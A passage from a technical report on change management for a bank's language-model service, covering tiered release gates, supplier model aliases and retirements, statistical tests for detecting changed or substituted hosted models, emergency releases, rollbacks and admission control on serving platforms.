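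The need for speed is a weak reason to skip automatic checks. A program could have counted the rows in Cloudflare's feature file and rejected it for exceeding the limit of 200 in well under a second. Cloudflare wrote that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Gradual release slows each change more than it limits the number of changes. Cloudflare, for example, releases its Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs, in waves that often overlap, and started more than 50 of these deployments in seven days. However, overlapping releases make it harder to tell which change caused a fault, as Anthropic found.

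People can also explain away a warning when they are in a hurry. Meta (2026) describes health signals so noisy that engineers convince themselves a real problem is probably flakiness. The bank should set the limits for stopping a rollout before it starts, so that the engineer who wants the change doesn't decide on the spot what counts as noise.

### Sorting changes by their possible effect

The bank's scope table has a single row for changes to prompts, filters and settings, all of which get a short evaluation. A short evaluation is more than a change to a log setting needs but not enough for switching off a privacy filter, so four tiers would fit better than one.

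| Tier | Possible effect on what customers get | Examples | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | How long the bank keeps logs; colours on an internal dashboard | Automatic check of format and permitted values |
| 2 | A change within limits the bank has already tested | Traffic share between two approved versions; a threshold moved within its tested range | Automatic check against the tested limits, then gradual release |
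| 3 | Different answers | New prompt wording; default effort; a flag that adds an instruction | Tests for each risk and type of request, then gradual release |
| 4 | Loss of a safeguard, or a new power or model | Filter switched off; permission to send email; a silent model made live | Full evaluation, named approver, then gradual release |

A change's tier should depend on the worst value the setting accepts, whatever the person making the change intends. A prompt field accepts any text, so a prompt edit belongs in at least tier 3, even if it adds only one line. The bank can keep its exemption for spelling corrections if a program confirms that only the spelling has changed. A flag belongs in the same tier as whatever it turns on.

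The bank can move a setting to a lower tier by limiting the values the setting accepts. If engineers often adjust the filter threshold, the bank could test 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 once and let the system accept only those values. Engineers could then switch among them without a new evaluation until the bank changed the filter model or the reply model.

Changes to data also need a tier. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or how the system ranks retrieved documents, and after any major update to the documents themselves. The tests check for the differences that would matter to the bank, namely new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information. They don't require the wording to stay identical.

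The person requesting a change shouldn't choose its tier. The gate's owner can assign a tier to each setting in advance, and any setting without one should start in tier 4, as unlisted changes do in the scope table.

An auditor can test the tier assignments by taking 30 recent changes from tier 1 and replaying the same stored customer requests with the settings from before and after each change. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should first run the requests twice with the old settings to measure how much the answers normally vary. If a supposedly harmless change alters the answers by more than this normal variation, the setting belongs in a higher tier, and the bank should check its earlier changes to that setting too.

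## Model changes made by outside suppliers

The bank's model can change even if every setting the bank controls has a gate, because other companies control part of the served state. Suppose the bank now sends complaint letters to a language model on a supplier's servers, and its application names that model in each request. The supplier can point the name at a newer model, retire the model, or change the filters and software around it. A model can also change on the bank's own servers if they download it by name from a public site whenever they start. Nobody at the bank deploys anything in these cases, so nothing triggers the gate.

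The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how 23 financial firms managed technology changes, using data from 2019. Most of them did not track changes made by third parties, and firms said that suppliers often didn't announce them. Regulated firms reported nearly 1,000 incidents to the FCA that year. Of these, 18% came from third parties, and 22% of those came from a change the third party had made, which is about 40 incidents, or 4% of the total. The real number may have been higher, since a firm that doesn't track its suppliers' changes can easily blame a fault on something else. The data predate the wide use of hosted language models, so they are only indirect evidence of how firms treat AI suppliers now.

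### Names that move

OpenAI's API accepts the model name "chat-latest", an alias for a recent ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced this alias on 28 May 2026 and moved it to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An application that used it throughout would have run on four model versions in under five months without any change to its own code. OpenAI also changed what the alias stood for, from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users by October.

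OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated version of the model for customers to use instead of the alias, and recommends a different model for production. OpenAI now announces each change, but Willison (2025) called an earlier alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

Suppliers also sell fixed versions, but an auditor can't always recognize one by its name. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, while "claude-opus-4-6" is a fixed version. *Model IDs and versioning* says Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and calls it a common misconception that the undated names switch to newer versions. The auditor should check every model name in the bank's code against the supplier's current documentation. If the API returns the exact version with each answer, the bank should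 log that too.

### Retirements

A fixed model version remains available only until the supplier retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, but says previews may get only about two weeks. It can retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, but promises as much notice as reasonably possible. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave exactly 60 days for Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027.

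The bank shouldn't rely only on the promised minimum notice period when planning. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Neither name indicates a preview or a specialized variant, and OpenAI's list doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

The time available to test a replacement can be shorter still. OpenAI announced in June that it would shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement, but by November it instead recommended GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October. A customer who wanted the newer model had 46 days to test it before the shutdown.

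When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the model's fine-tuned versions. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to create new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, so a bank that loses its fine-tuned version after that date may be unable to repeat the training on the replacement model.

Notice periods also depend on who hosts the model. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, and Google does the same for those it manages. In March 2026 DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, promised only 14 days' notice for the models on its platform.

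Once a supplier retires a model, requests for it may fail or may go to a different model. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error. This stops the bank's replies to complaints, but it doesn't expose customers to an untested model unless somebody hurriedly switches to one. A redirect is harder to notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, even though the requested name included a version number.

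Cloud platforms may also upgrade customers before the retirement date. Change Radar, an outside monitoring service, reports in *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. The bank should find out how each supplier handles requests for a retired model name and, where it can choose, have them return an error rather than redirect to another model. It also needs a fallback model that has already passed the release gate.

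Some of this tracking is easy to automate. OpenAI's list of models has an optional field for the shutdown date, which a program can read every day. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, so the bank could see which of its applications still use a model that is about to be shut down.

### Changes around a fixed model

Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration behind a model ID fixed, but it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token from the model's probabilities. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Faults in these components can be more serious, as in 2025, when a routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers.

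OpenAI made a similar change on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It had released both models three days earlier and kept their names the same after the fix. OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. If the bank had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned letters on 23 September, its gate record would describe a version that OpenAI no longer served. The fix improved the models, but if the bank had adjusted its prompt to compensate for the bug, that adjustment might now make the results worse.

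### Files from a public hub

A server that runs an open model often downloads it from Hugging Face at start-up. If the start-up command gives only the repository's name, the server normally takes the latest files from the main branch, which the publisher can change at any time. After a change, any server that starts without a saved copy downloads the new files, so the bank may run old and new versions side by side. The same can happen after somebody overwrites a file in the bank's own storage.

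Besides the weights, a downloaded model repository usually contains a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a template that arranges the conversation for the model. Some repositories also include program code that the server runs. A change to the tokenizer, template or code can change the model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository a commit hash, and the bank can pin its download to that hash. Pinning to a branch name or tag isn't enough, because the publisher can point either one to a different commit. Some servers have separate version settings for the weights, tokenizer and code, so the auditor should check each one.

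Pinning controls which files the server downloads but doesn't keep them available. After Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, a server that relied on downloading it from Microsoft's repository would have failed to start, even with the right hash. The bank can avoid this by keeping an internal copy, testing that copy at the gate, and blocking its production servers from reaching the public site. A server that still starts with the connection blocked doesn't depend on a fresh download.

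### Limits of pinning and contracts

| Choice | What it controls | What can still change or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version of a hosted model | The weights behind the name | Filters, routing and serving software; the supplier can retire the version |
| Pinned commit of a public repository | The files that the server downloads | The publisher can delete the repository |
| Internal copy | The files and their availability | The bank has to collect security fixes itself, and can't copy a closed model |
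| Notice period in a contract | The time to test a change | The supplier may not regard a change as one that needs notice |

Attendees at the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to require suppliers to say how they will communicate changes. A clause that covers only "new model versions" would miss most of the changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the examples above. The bank should also ask for advance notice of changes to filters, routing and serving software, except for urgent security fixes, which the supplier would report afterwards.

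The notice has to be long enough for the bank to fix problems as well as find them. If a full evaluation takes three days and a replacement model typically needs three rounds of prompt changes, each requiring a week of work and another evaluation, the bank needs 33 days, so 14 days' notice would be too short and 60 would be comfortable.

### Comparing a served model with a reference sample

The bank can also test whether a supplier's model has changed by using only the model's answers. This is called a black-box test because it doesn't require access to the supplier's servers. Language models usually give varied answers to the same question, so one different answer proves little, and the test has to compare two collections of answers.

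Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this out as a statistical test:

1. Collect several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts from a trusted reference. This can be a local copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date, such as the day it passed the gate.
2. Collect new answers from the API to the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
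4. Calculate D = A + B − 2C. A is the average count for two reference answers, B is the average for two new answers, and C is the average for one of each.
5. Mix the two collections, split them at random and calculate D again. Repeat this many times to find out how large D gets by chance.

If the model hasn't changed, A, B and C should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If instead A is 12, B is 14 and C is 10, then D is 6. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a D of at least 6, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank can conclude that something has changed.

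On average, D is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. The test can therefore miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose the old model wrote "fee waived" half the time and "claim denied" the other half, and the new one writes "fee denied" and "claim waived" equally often. Each word appears in each position as often as before, so D would be zero on average, even though the bank's customers would be getting different answers.

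Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from each version being compared. They set the false alarm rate at 5%. The median detection rate was 77.4% for models they had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in the text), but much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not.

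"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, each costing less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of the eleven may still have been serving the same model, since quantization or a mistake in the sampling settings can also cause a detectable difference.

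*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results with the same method. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms. For larger models, it also fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. The two papers used similar prompts and answer lengths, so the bank shouldn't assume that either detection rate applies to its own letters. It can measure its own rate by swapping in a model it knows is different and counting how often the test detects the swap.

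### Cheaper and more sensitive tests in 2026

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost of checking for model changes by looking only at the first token of each answer. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token, most prompts give the same first token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost equally probable, and the first token switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of them clearly more probable. The researchers find such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They collect 50 reference answers to each of five prompts, and each later check takes only 15 requests.

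Suppose each of the five prompts is a perfect tie between two answers. If the model hasn't changed, its three answers to a given prompt will agree 25% of the time, and they will agree on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. If a change has broken all the ties, they will agree on all five prompts in every check. A bank that ran this check hourly and treated full agreement as an alarm would get about nine false alarms a year, so it should wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

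The method scored 0.9 at detecting small, deliberate changes to nine open models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at a similar cost, even after Chauvin's team adapted it to temperature zero. The team also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the Mistral redirect. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

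The method is less useful for some of the newest models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Without control of the temperature, the bank can't put the model in the state where ties are most sensitive. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. The bank could still compare full answers at the default settings with answers from an earlier date, but this would take more requests.

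*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting when a supplier sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The test uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely each answer is. It adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an unknown temperature, and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than legitimate variation in settings would explain.

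When about 20 of 200 requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. But when answers were long, it almost never detected one deployment that was running the previous release of the same model. Under the same calibration, Gao and colleagues' test caught none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where Mei's team compared the two tests. The bank can't use *API-TAIL* on a closed model because the test requires the model's weights.

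*KBF* (2026) detects when a reseller has substituted a different model, using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It needs only access to the official API, which it compares with the reseller's. In a test across 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Sixteen controls are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a method with a 10% rate would still have about a 19% chance of raising none.

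### Changes that the tests miss

A test that identifies which model is answering may be poor at detecting an update to that model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from updating a model that the supplier still considers the same. Methods for telling models apart often average out variation within one model, which could include the change the customer wants to find.

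Rare faults are hard to detect. Anthropic's routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or one or two in a sample of 200. *API-TAIL* needed at least six very unlikely answers to raise an alarm in its main tests, so it would probably have missed a fault that rare, even with access to the weights.

A change may affect only requests that the test doesn't include. If a supplier tightens a filter and the model starts refusing letters about fraud, Wikipedia prompts won't reveal it. The bank should test with invented letters that resemble its real ones, with extra examples of rare but serious complaints. It should also replace some of them regularly, because a dishonest supplier could recognize the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the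 test doesn't certify that a supplier is serving the right model.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it is running. In their test, using it reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. But the supplier has to offer it, and the bank has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

When an alarm shows that the model's answers have changed, the bank should run the gate's evaluations on the live model to check whether they are worse. If the model fails, the bank should switch to the approved fallback. The bank should record each alarm and supplier notice in the same list as its own production changes, with the date the change took effect and the evaluation that followed. For example, if the supplier pointed an alias to a new model on 7 October and the bank tested that model on 12 October, customers had an ungated model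 for five days.

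## Hotfixes, rollbacks and emergency releases

An emergency release skips or shortens the normal checks to end an incident. Engineers often call this "break glass", after fire alarms that are set off by breaking a pane of glass. If a bank's model is sending customers each other's account details and the release gate takes six hours, following the normal process means six more hours of leaks. The bank might instead release a hotfix, a small and hurried change that repairs a fault in production, or roll back to an earlier version.

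The gate may also fail during an outage, because it needs servers, storage and logins that may stop along with the model. Cloudflare had a similar problem. Its staff reached their internal tools through the company's own security products, so a failure of the whole network could lock them out of the tools they needed to repair it.

A bank that forbids emergency releases will probably have them anyway. An engineer with an administrator account who sees customers' details leaking will use the account to intervene, perhaps without recording what changed. It is safer to build an emergency path in advance, write a rule that exempts it from the normal release gates, and track how often people use it.

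### Four ways to respond

| Response | When it is right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Customers can manage without it for a few hours | Work piles up, or the switch itself has a fault |
| Return to the last approved version | That version passes the current gate with the current prompt and filters | It has faults that the bank has since learned to test for |
| Release a fix through a shortened gate | Customers need the feature, and the most important tests fit into the time available | The omitted tests would have found a fault |
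| Release a fix with no gate | The gate is down or too slow, and the other three responses are impossible or would do more harm | Anything |

The bank should normally consider these in order, since the first two don't put anything new into production. But even switching something off can cause an outage, which is how Cloudflare's 25-minute outage of 5 December 2025 began.

According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers responded to a critical vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites, by increasing the amount of each request that the company's firewall could inspect from 128 KB to 1 MB. They released this change gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, and that instruction went to every server within seconds.

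The engineers followed a written procedure, and the company had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents. But nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and the affected sites returned error pages.

The engineers caused the outage by turning off the testing tool, which wasn't the urgent change. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, so they could probably have turned it off gradually if the deployment system had allowed that for this kind of setting. Because one urgent change doesn't justify rushing the others, an auditor reviewing an incident should check whether each change needed to be fast.

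A faster emergency release path would have shortened the 25 minutes by at most about a minute. Automated alerts arrived three minutes after the change, engineers reversed it 21 minutes later, and the reversal took about a minute to reach the whole network.

### A six-hour gate and a 30-minute deadline

Suppose the bank's gate takes six hours to test a prompt change. A new prompt passes on Monday and goes live. At 14:00 on Wednesday an employee finds another customer's account number in a letter, and a quick search finds the same fault in about one letter in 200, or about six an hour at the model's usual rate of 1,200 letters an hour. By 14:08 an engineer has traced the leak to one sentence in the prompt and wants to delete it. The head of privacy wants the leak stopped by 14:30.

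If the bank sends the fix through the full gate and leaves the old prompt running, the result arrives at 20:08, after about 37 more leaks. But the bank can stop the leaks before it releases the fix. Somebody could have switched the model off at 14:03, before anyone knew the cause, and asked employees to write the replies themselves. If they write 300 an hour, the bank will be about 5,500 letters behind by 20:08. The bank can send a late letter the next day, but it can't take back a leaked account number. If it can tolerate the delay, it doesn't need an emergency release.

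Now suppose the bank can't tolerate the delay, because some of the letters tell customers how to stop a fraudulent payment. The bank can return to last week's prompt if that prompt passes today's gate with the current model. Otherwise it can use a shortened gate. The engineer could spend 20 minutes testing the fixed prompt on the letters that leaked and on 600 others. If the model still leaked in one letter in 200, the test would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one leak among the 600. The shortened gate should also include a few tests for the worst faults a prompt change could introduce, such as instructions that send a fraud victim to the wrong place.

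If the fixed prompt passes, the model can start writing letters again at 14:30. The full gate, which the engineer also started at 14:08, will still be running then. By the time it finishes, the model will have written almost 6,800 letters with a prompt that has passed only part of the gate. The bank should mark those letters so that it can find and correct them if the full run fails.

Releasing the fix without running the gate makes sense only if the gate's servers are down and the bank has no safe version to return to. Even then, a second person can read a one-sentence change in a minute, and until the gate is working again, employees can check each letter before it goes out.

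### Why a rollback needs a gate too

A rollback restores a model version that passed an older gate, with an older prompt and older filters. Engineers tend to regard the rollback as safe because of that earlier pass, even though it didn't cover the current prompt and filters.

Suppose version 4 of the bank's model passed the release gate in May, and version 5 replaced it in July. The bank then rewrote the prompt to tell the model to put account numbers between special markers, which the filter uses to find and remove them. In September, after a complaint, the bank added a test on letters from customers in financial difficulty. In November, version 5 develops a serious fault, and an engineer restores version 4.

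If the engineer restores only the weights, customers get a combination nobody has tested. Version 4 may ignore the instruction about markers, and the filter would then miss the account numbers. If the engineer also restores the prompt and filter from May, the bank has tested that combination, but the prompt contains May's overdraft fee. In either case, the bank has never run the September test on version 4, which might fail it.

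xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on an update that brought old instructions back into use. A version saved as "good" may also contain the fault, as happened at Azure Front Door, where the faulty configuration had entered the last known good snapshot before servers began to crash. If the older model came from an outside supplier, the supplier may have retired it.

The bank can prepare for this by keeping a standby, a complete combination of model, prompt, filters and settings that it could switch to at any time. Whenever it changes the gate's tests, or something the standby shares with the live system, it runs the gate on the standby too. This roughly doubles the number of gate runs, but most of the extra work is machine time, and the bank wouldn't have time for it during an incident. Returning to a standby that passed the gate last week is an ordinary approved release, but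 returning to anything else is an emergency release, even if the model is marked as approved in the registry.

Some systems, such as Cloudflare's Snapstone and SageMaker's template pipeline, can roll back changes automatically. The auditor should include these rollbacks in the list of production changes and look for a gate record for each.

People also need to practise rollbacks. When the FCA asked financial firms how to limit the harm from failed changes, workshop attendees stressed comprehensive, well-tested rollback plans that cover what to tell customers about alternative channels. The bank could specify in its plan who asks employees to start writing letters by hand.

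### The parts of an emergency procedure

A sound emergency release procedure has six parts: a short list of people who may declare an emergency, a stated reason, a record of exactly what went live, an automatic notice, an expiry time and a full run of the release gates afterwards. A European regulation and a widely available override from Google each cover some of these parts.

Binary Authorization, an optional check in Google Kubernetes Engine, stops a container image from starting if it breaks the operator's policy, for example because it lacks a signed statement that it passed certain tests. In *Deploy only what you trust*, Google's announcement of the feature, Guo explains that it includes an override because some deployments, especially emergency fixes, do not follow the required process.

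To use breakglass, an engineer adds a "break-glass" label to the Pod's specification. In the example in Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the policy blocks every image, so a request to create a Pod fails. The engineer adds the label and resends the request, and the Pod starts.

Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets rules for how financial firms in the European Union change their technology. The regulation allows emergency changes but requires firms to assess and approve each one afterwards.

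| Part | GKE's override label | Regulation 2024/1774 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may declare | No separate approver in the documented steps | Approvers must be independent of the people who request and make the change; emergency access on a need-to-use or ad hoc basis |
| Reason | No field for one | Firms document the purpose and scope of a change |
| Record | An audit log entry for every use | Firms document emergency changes, including workarounds and patches |
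| Notice | Possible, if the operator sets up an alert | Firms communicate the details of a change |
| Expiry | None; somebody has to remove the label | Access ends without undue delay once it is unnecessary; no time limit on the change itself |
| Gate afterwards | Not part of the feature | Firms re-evaluate, assess and approve the change, with no stated deadline |

GKE's override label has the strongest logging, because Google records every use, even when the image complies with the policy. The log entry may still not identify the model. If the container downloads its weights from storage when it starts, the bank also has to log the weights' hash, along with the prompt, filters and settings.

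The label has no expiry time, which could be a bigger problem than the missing reason. If an engineer forgets to remove it from the template Kubernetes uses to create Pods, every later Pod from that template skips the check, even if its image is different. Google also still accepts an older form of the override, an annotation, so an auditor who searches the specifications only for the label could miss some uses. The log is a better place to look because both forms produce log entries.

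Google's override for Cloud Run, a service that runs containers without the customer managing servers, is slightly stricter. According to Google Cloud, the user clicks a button and enters a justification. A user could enter just "urgent", so the bank should require an incident number that somebody can look up.

The regulation is strongest on what happens after an emergency change. Its mention of workarounds matters for machine learning, because a temporary workaround is often a disabled filter or an extra line in a prompt, and people forget to remove them. The regulation doesn't mention models or prompts, but Article 17 covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters", and a firm would struggle to argue that its chatbot's prompt is none of these.

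The bank has to fill in the gaps itself. It could let any of four incident managers declare an emergency, but not for a fix they wrote themselves. The override could notify the gate's owner automatically and expire after 24 hours. Undoing the fix at that point would bring the original fault back, so it would be safer to switch to the approved standby or turn the feature off. The full gate should start at the same time as the emergency release. If the release fails the full gate, the bank has a new incident, and a manager who wants to keep the release running should have to sign for it.

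### The FCA's figures on emergency changes

The best public numbers on emergency changes come from the FCA's review of 2019 data. The firms it studied made over 33,000 emergency changes that year. These made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. An earlier pilot using 2018 data from four other firms found an average of 7.5%.

On average, 1.5% of the emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA offers two possible explanations that don't depend on the normal checks being ineffective. An incident was often already open for the problem that the change addressed, so a new fault might not have been recorded as a new incident. Firms may also take particular care with emergency changes.

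The first explanation alone could reverse the comparison. If firms recorded one in 15 of the new faults under an incident that was already open, the true emergency rate would be slightly above 1.6%. The overall figure also includes nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major, 3.8% of which caused incidents. Assuming one million changes in total, the rate for the rest would be about 1.4%, which is below the recorded emergency rate.

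A more basic problem with using these figures to defend ungated releases is that most of the 33,000 emergency changes probably had some checks, since the FCA defines an emergency change as one that follows an expedited process. The figures compare quick checks with normal ones and include no separate rate for changes that had no checks. They also cover all kinds of technology, where a failed change often causes an obvious interruption, but a model that starts quoting the wrong fee causes no incident until somebody notices.

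Newer reports don't provide a new rate. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents at EU financial firms in 2025 and attributes 19% of them to process failures. Firms initially stabilized most incidents through rapid technical interventions, but the report doesn't give the number of interventions that were emergency changes. The FCA's *Information on cyber security* (2025) groups change management problems with delayed payments and late submissions in a broad "Technology" category, so its later incident counts don't show how many incidents involved change management.

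The volume of changes has grown at some banks. The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee flags change management failures as top cause of ICT incidents* reports that one bank claimed to have made over five million changes in 2025 while reducing its failure rate. If 3% of those were emergency changes, the bank would have made about 410 of them a day, too many for managers to review properly.

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, offers a rough comparison from outside finance by surveying software teams on the share of their deployments that are unplanned and follow a production incident. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, only 7.3% of teams put that share below 2%, while 26.1% put it between 8% and 16%, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* Some of those repairs will have gone through every normal check,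 so a team's rate of emergency releases could be much lower than this share.

### How many people should have access

After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare concluded that its emergency path was too narrow, since only a handful of people could use it and it gave access to only some of the tools they would need. The company reviewed the tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change production. It then built backup ways to authorize access to 18 key services, with new emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering organization.

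This was a reasonable response to the risk of being locked out, but an inventory of paths to production should include each of the 18 backup routes. During an outage, an attacker might now be able to change a service with a stolen account that would previously have been useless. Cloudflare's description of the drill gives the number of participants but not how long they took to get access or whether anything failed.

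For the bank, the benefit of giving more people emergency access shrinks quickly. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering a call within ten minutes at 3 a.m. If they miss calls independently of one another, the chance that nobody answers in time is 20% with one person, 4% with two and 0.16% with four. A fifth person hardly lowers that chance, but 50 accounts give an attacker more than 12 times as many targets as four.

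The bank could therefore give permanent emergency access to about four people and let them grant it to others for the length of an incident, which fits Article 21's ad hoc basis. The system for granting temporary access might fail in the same outage, so it needs a backup that doesn't depend on the bank's usual login service. A drill should test that backup. It should also test the controls by checking whether the gate's owner received the notice, whether the access ended on time and whether anyone ran the full gate afterwards. The Azure engineers who did the manual cleanup had plenty of access, and nothing stopped them from bypassing ConfigShield.

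### Signs of routine use

An emergency path can become the normal one without anyone deciding that it should. If the gate takes six hours and the override takes five minutes, engineers with a deadline will be tempted to call routine releases emergencies. Each of the following signs of overuse can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should check a few cases before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
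|---|---|
| The share of emergency releases rises for several months | One long incident needed many small fixes |
| Emergency releases have no matching incident | Somebody forgot to link the records |
| One team or component accounts for most of them | An old system breaks often |
| They cluster before deadlines or contain new features | Heavy traffic before a deadline causes real faults |
| Engineers use the override for images that would have passed the check | The label stayed in a template after a real emergency |
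| Temporary fixes outlive their expiry, or nobody runs the gate afterwards | The gate was down for longer than expected |
| Approvers never refuse a request | There were few requests, and all were sound |

Old systems may be an innocent reason for some emergency changes. The FCA found a link between emergency changes and older technology. Firms with less old technology made fewer emergency changes and had more success with them. Approvers also rarely refuse changes in ordinary change management. In 2019, firms' change advisory boards, which review major changes, approved over 90% of those they saw, and some boards rejected none.

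Matching emergency releases to incidents is probably the most useful test. Suppose the bank classed 60 production changes as emergencies last quarter, and only 14 of them match an incident. The auditor should read the stated reasons for the other 46. Some may belong to incidents that nobody recorded. The rest were bypasses, because they don't meet the written conditions for the exemption.

The European Central Bank has begun reviewing change management at more than 30 banks. KPMG expects supervisors to ask whether frequent exceptions reflect structural weaknesses in planning or design. At the bank with 46 emergency releases, the weakness might be the gate. If 35 of those releases were small prompt corrections, a six-hour gate is probably too slow for them, and disciplining the engineers would mostly teach them to write better justifications for bypassing it. The bank could give such corrections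 a 20-minute test and count the emergency releases again next quarter. If the number hardly falls, the gate's speed wasn't the main reason people were avoiding it.

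## Enforcing the gate where models are loaded

A check in the release pipeline covers only models released through that pipeline. The main design solution is for the serving platform to reject any model without proof that it passed the gate, a form of admission control.

The tests can stay at the release gate, which still takes hours to evaluate a model and then issues a proof of approval. The platform has to check only that proof and the files it refers to. An engineer can still put an unapproved file in storage, but the servers won't load it. Like any gate close to production, this check also covers deployment paths that nobody has mapped.

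### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google runs a check of this kind on its own services. They run on Borg, an internal system that starts more than 4 billion containers a week, as Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report. The check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), is meant to stop any one employee, or an attacker using that employee's account, from reaching user data alone. Google last updated its public description in May 2024, so some details may have changed. BAB works in four steps:

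1. The owners of a service write a policy for its identity, the account under which its programs run and reach data. By default, the policy accepts only code from Google's main repository, which normally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. A signed build record must link the program to that code. Settings supplied at deployment go through the same review, as does any change to the policy.
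2. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller asks BAB whether it meets the policy. This happens even if the person has permission to deploy the service.
3. If the job meets the policy, the controller starts it and issues a certificate that proves its identity to other services. Otherwise, the controller refuses the job.
4. At least once a day, BAB checks the jobs that have already started against the current policy. If one doesn't comply, BAB notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job.

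The review of settings would help the bank by preventing an engineer from quietly starting vLLM with runtime loading switched on. The certificate would also help, because a job started outside the normal route wouldn't have one, so other services could refuse to give it data. The bank could copy this by having its router send customer requests only to servers with a valid certificate. A forgotten server with an untested model would then get no customer requests, even if it was still running.

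In an emergency, a developer can override the refusal with a flag and a written justification. BAB logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both Google's central security team and the service's owners. The override also lets staff release a fix when BAB itself has failed. The daily check still finds jobs released this way, so a forgotten override keeps producing notices.

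Every Borg service must have a policy, but a service without access to sensitive data, or one with an approved exception, may have a policy that requires only traceable code or turns BAB off. In rare cases, a service with access to sensitive data can also opt out of having jobs blocked at deployment if its owners give an adequate reason, though the daily check still applies. An auditor should therefore ask how many of the policies can block a job.

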